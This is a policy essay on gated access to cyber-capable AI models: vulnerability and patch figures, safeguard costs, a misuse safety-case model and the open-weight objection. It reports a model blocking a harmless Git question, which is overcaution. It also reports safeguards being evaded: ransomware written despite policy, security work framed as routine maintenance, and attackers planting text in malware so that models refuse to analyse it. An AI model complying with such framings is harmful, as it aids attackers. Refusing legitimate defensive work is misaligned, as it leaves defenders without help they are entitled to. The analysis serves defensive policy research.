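A Lawfare article by the team that wrote the IAPS report raises a similar problem, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning model access into defensive capacity where it is most needed. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, calls the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and argues that the US government should expand them. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking who receives the defensive benefits, as well as whether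 AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker can pick the weakest of thousands of targets, while each small organization has to defend its own messy collection of software. OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy is partly a response to this problem.

### What Glasswing partners found

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more between April and October. Partners or assessors had rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical.

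The partners' figure comes from a survey. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, 33 organizations responded, reporting an average of about 3,900 flaws each. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports that Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher.

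That estimate assumes the partners who didn't answer found nearly as many flaws each as those who did. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, so for the total to reach five times 129,000, the other 167 or so would have to average about 3,100 flaws each, around 80% of the average for the 33 that answered. But most members joined in June and had less time to look, and partners with impressive results may have been more willing to report them. The true total is surely higher than 129,000, but five times higher may be optimistic.

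Results from individual partners show more clearly what the model changed. Anthropic reported after the first month that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and said the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

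These numbers are strong evidence that Mythos helps defenders. They are weaker evidence for restricting it, because Mozilla would have found the same 271 flaws if the model had been on sale to everyone. The gate helped only with flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with Mythos and used before Mozilla fixed them, and a count of discoveries doesn't measure how many of those there were.

### How many flaws did anyone fix?

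Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws found. That figure understates the share defenders had fixed, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

The record for open-source software is more detailed because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what Claude models have found there and what happened next. The dashboard includes work from before Glasswing began.

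| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without the outside firms' check. Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers through the firms, partly because Anthropic and the firms couldn't write reports fast enough.

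Even if all 629 patches came in the seven months after Glasswing started, that is about 90 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws. Anthropic puts critical and high-severity flaws first, so the most dangerous ones should be fixed sooner, and AI tools may speed up the repairs. But thousands of known flaws would still be unfixed after a head start of 6 to 12 months.

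#### VulnCheck's criticism

The security company VulnCheck has followed the same data since April and is much less impressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 were waiting to be sent.

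The ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 probably come from the same set of flaws, because the ledger's fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087 reports. If so, the ledger still lists about 400 patched flaws as only disclosed, perhaps because Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends. Either way, maintainers haven't fixed most of the flaws reported to them.

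Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. That makes the project look worse than it is, because most of those findings are unverified and Anthropic hasn't reported them to the maintainers who would fix them.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate entry as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger's increase from 2 duplicates in September to 1,670 in November therefore suggests poor bookkeeping more than discovery by others. Garrity also misread this increase, taking it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. Flaws that someone else already knew about are listed as "withdrawn", which has 419 entries covering several reasons.

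VulnCheck's claims about quality are better supported. According to the dashboard, 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but this includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer won't bother to fix. The figure also doesn't cover reports that skipped the review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and the other six were minor. In an earlier batch, according to VulnCheck, only one of five reported flaws in curl was real. Experts have searched curl's code for years, so it may be an unusually hard place to find flaws, but every false report takes up a maintainer's time.

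Anthropic doesn't dispute that people are the bottleneck. In October it said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it launched a scanner that lets maintainers run scans and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Both steps get information out faster but leave the checking to people who have less time than Anthropic does. Techzine had already reported in May that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

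Attackers have exploited few of the flaws that Claude found. VulnCheck credits 442 flaws to Anthropic and knows of 2 that were exploited. For AI-discovered flaws generally, Todd reports 14 exploited out of 1,061 in the first half of 2026, roughly the usual rate for all vulnerabilities. A dangerous flaw can go unexploited because a maintainer fixes it before attackers notice it. Attackers also choose flaws by how easily they can reach the target and how much they can earn, so they never use most real vulnerabilities.

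### What the blocks cost defenders

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Security professionals without approval are therefore normally blocked, as Anthropic intends. The company considers only some of these blocks mistakes, particularly those on secure coding, and is trying to reduce those mistakes.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a case that looks like a plain mistake. In April, Graham Helton, who writes about offensive security, asked Claude Code to pick out interesting patterns in the new options for Git hooks. These are small scripts that the version-control tool Git runs automatically, for example when a programmer saves a change. Attackers can hide commands in them, but Helton's question was about how a common tool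 works. Claude Code returned an error saying that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

The error message included two suggestions, applying to the Cyber Verification Program or switching to an older model. Helton applied and got approval for dual-use work a few days later. That wait is a minor inconvenience for someone doing research at their own pace, but not for someone responding to a break-in.

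The same account says that, within days of blocking a harmless question, the safeguards let through a prohibited request. Helton's approval email said that uses such as writing ransomware were still prohibited, but Opus 4.7 wrote some ransomware anyway. Helton also thought the verification "wasn't exactly robust". This was one user's experience in the programme's first weeks, and Anthropic has since changed its models, classifiers and entry requirements.

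Attackers can also turn the safeguards against defenders. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the IT services company WWT, says that some attackers now put text in their malware to make AI models refuse to analyse it. Suppose the hospital's security team uses a model to sort suspicious files overnight. A file containing a paragraph about nerve agents might trigger a block, and the team would find an error in the morning instead of a warning. WWT sells services to companies with this problem, so its account should be read with some caution, but any attacker could easily copy the trick. A sensible defender would treat a refusal as a reason to look at the file, and would have another model ready.

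WWT recommends that defenders apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes in advance. This only partly reduces the burden on defenders, since approval for cyber work may not help when a request is blocked over chemical weapons concerns.

Cases like Helton's show what can go wrong but not how often. To measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders, a researcher would give the same defensive tasks to matched groups of analysts, some with the standard safeguards and some without, and compare how much they finished and how long it took. The tasks should include malware with planted text, since real analysts will encounter it. OpenAI's completion rates for each tier help, but they measure only whether the model complied, not how much time a blocked analyst loses, which may be an hour or just the time it takes to rephrase the question.

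### A model of how much safeguards deter attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one for an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues assume every safeguard can be beaten eventually and ask how long it takes. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than attackers are willing to spend, many will give up.

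The developer first pays outside testers to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long they take. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the tester carries on, but the developer adds the time a banned user would need to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The result is a curve, *E*(*r*), giving the total time a person has to spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.

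Experts then estimate four other things: the number of attempts each year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long attackers are willing to keep trying (a distribution, *f*(*t*)), and the chance that someone who spends time *t* will succeed (*p*(*t*)). The expected damage per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer works this out for two cases, one with no AI assistant available and one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference between the two results is the assistant's uplift.

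Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the time an attack takes. If an attacker sends *Q* requests a week, an unrestricted model would answer *r* of them in *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the attacker needs *E*(*r*) weeks more to get equally far:

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unrestricted(*r*/*Q*)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices a year try to break into hospital networks, and the safeguards double the time they need.

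| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Success with no model | Success with unrestricted model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 8 weeks | 30 | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| 16 weeks | 10 | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| **Expected break-ins per year** | | **1.7** | **16** | **8** |

An attacker who gives up after 8 weeks gets only as far with the safeguarded model as in 4 weeks with the unrestricted one, so the chance of success falls from 20% to 10%. Overall, the safeguards prevent 8 break-ins a year, but there are still 6.3 more a year than there would be without the model. Clymer and colleagues want developers to set a threshold for acceptable risk before release and keep testing afterwards.

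#### Does the safety case fit hacking?

The model fits only partly, because it covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend and not the state-sponsored groups and established criminal gangs behind some of the worst cases. Clymer and colleagues also call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In the hospital example, nobody really knows how many people try or how long they keep at it.

The approach works best for harms that take weeks and many requests, because the developer then has time to react. Clymer and colleagues allow a month to correct a dangerous release. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the threshold after somebody published a universal jailbreak, so a month was fast enough. Hacking can be much faster. One intruder took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and an attacker may need only a single working exploit. Clymer and colleagues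 leave such fast threats as an open problem.

Hacking can also cause harm in so many ways that it is hard to choose test requests that represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the malicious tasks that are easiest to get help with or that look most harmless. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with anything worse. But Fable 5 helped Amazon's researchers when they presented security work as routine maintenance, so a developer that used this test honestly would often fail it. The developer would then have to argue that the tasks its model helped with give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

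### The open-weight objection

If criminals can get the same help from an open-weight model retrained to stop refusing, the gates hinder only defenders.

Suppose that, in the hospital example, an open-weight model closes part of the gap between no model and the unrestricted frontier model, and each attacker uses whichever tool works better.

| Share of the gap the open-weight model has closed | Break-ins per year with the gate | Break-ins prevented by the gate |
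|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 |
| 75% | 12 | 4 |
| 100% | 16 | 0 |

At first the open-weight model makes no difference, because attackers do better by working their way past the frontier model's safeguards. Once it has closed about 44% of the gap, attackers do better by switching to it. From then on the gate steadily loses value, until it prevents nothing when the gap closes completely.

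The developer should loosen the gate before then, because it also harms defenders. If wrongly blocked defenders leave flaws open that lead to three extra break-ins a year, the gate does more good than harm only until the open-weight model has closed about 79% of the gap. After that, it does more harm than good, even though it still stops some attackers.

A stronger gate would prevent more break-ins at first, but it is also more vulnerable to competition from open-weight models. If the safeguards were perfect, attackers would get nothing from the frontier model and would switch to an open-weight model as soon as one was of any use. Every improvement in open-weight models would then reduce the gate's value.

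#### Where the gap stands

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The early end of that range passed this week, and the late end is June 2027.

At least one rival was quicker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September and met the company's Critical threshold, is probably at least at the level Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, roughly matches the restricted Mythos 5.1 on simulated break-ins when its safeguards are off. The capability has spread quickly, but all these models are behind gates, and one well-guarded rival model gives attackers little help.

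The part of the forecast about models without safeguards matters most for the objection, and evidence from easy tasks doesn't settle it. In the Amazon case, weaker models could find the same bugs as Fable 5, but the researchers had used known flaws and ones they planted themselves. A more informative test would run the best open-weight models on problems that defeated earlier frontier models, such as the recent Chrome flaws that OpenAI used to test Astra.

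Restricting the best model leaves attackers with useful alternatives. While Anthropic was still keeping Mythos from the public, HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* noted that Google had confirmed the first zero-day exploit developed with AI and used by real attackers. One exploit doesn't show that they had anything close to Mythos.

#### What the objection leaves out

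The objection is strongest against gates on older models and routine tasks. Frontier developers keep releasing stronger models, so even if open-weight models match today's best by next summer, the newest frontier models will probably be ahead again. Developers can keep strict gates on the newest model and loosen them on older ones. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak Blue already follow roughly this pattern.

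Running a very large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware or a rented server, and the attacker has to make it work with hacking tools. These obstacles won't stop an organized gang, but they may stop some of the 60 novices who would give up after 4 weeks.

However, gates can push attackers from Claude or GPT to private copies of open-weight models, which deprives the developer of records it could use to warn victims. The break-in counts don't include this drawback. In the example, driving attackers away from the frontier model is good until they have an alternative that is nearly as useful. After that, the main effect is that the developer can no longer observe them.

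### Measuring the effect on attackers

To find the effect of a gate, a researcher has to compare attackers who face it with similar attackers who don't. The figures that the companies publish don't make this comparison. Tests by tier show how a model responds to a benchmark's prompts, bans show whom the developer caught, and VulnCheck's exploitation counts show which flaws attackers chose.

The most direct way to measure whether the gates slow attackers would be a trial in which volunteers attack a simulated network. One group would use the frontier model with its gates, another would use it without them, and a third would use the best open-weight model. Without the third group, the trial would overstate how much the gates slow attackers, because real attackers can switch to an open-weight model.

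Such a trial would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 people in each of two groups. If each person worked for 4 weeks, the trial would take about 66 years of full-time work. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% would need only about 80 people per group, but at 16 weeks each, that is still almost 50 years of work. Researchers could save a lot by measuring how far each person gets instead of only counting complete break-ins. The participants would still be volunteers, who don't fear prison and may give up sooner than someone expecting a ransom.

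Real attacks are weaker evidence than they could be because investigators usually can't tell which model the attackers used. After intruders got into the web-hosting company Vercel in April, its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped them up because they moved so fast and understood the company's systems so well. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't identify a model or show whether a gate slowed the intruders down.

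Changes in access provide natural experiments, because criminals who depend on a model should slow down or switch to another when they lose it. Fable 5's suspension in June is a weak test because the model had been on sale for only three days, so few criminals could have come to rely on it. A developer could learn more by loosening its safeguards for randomly chosen groups of approved customers at different times, and comparing how much defensive work each group finished and how much misuse investigators confirmed. This would measure quite well how much the safeguards hinder defenders, but it would provide less evidence about criminals outside the programme, who are the people the gates are mainly for.
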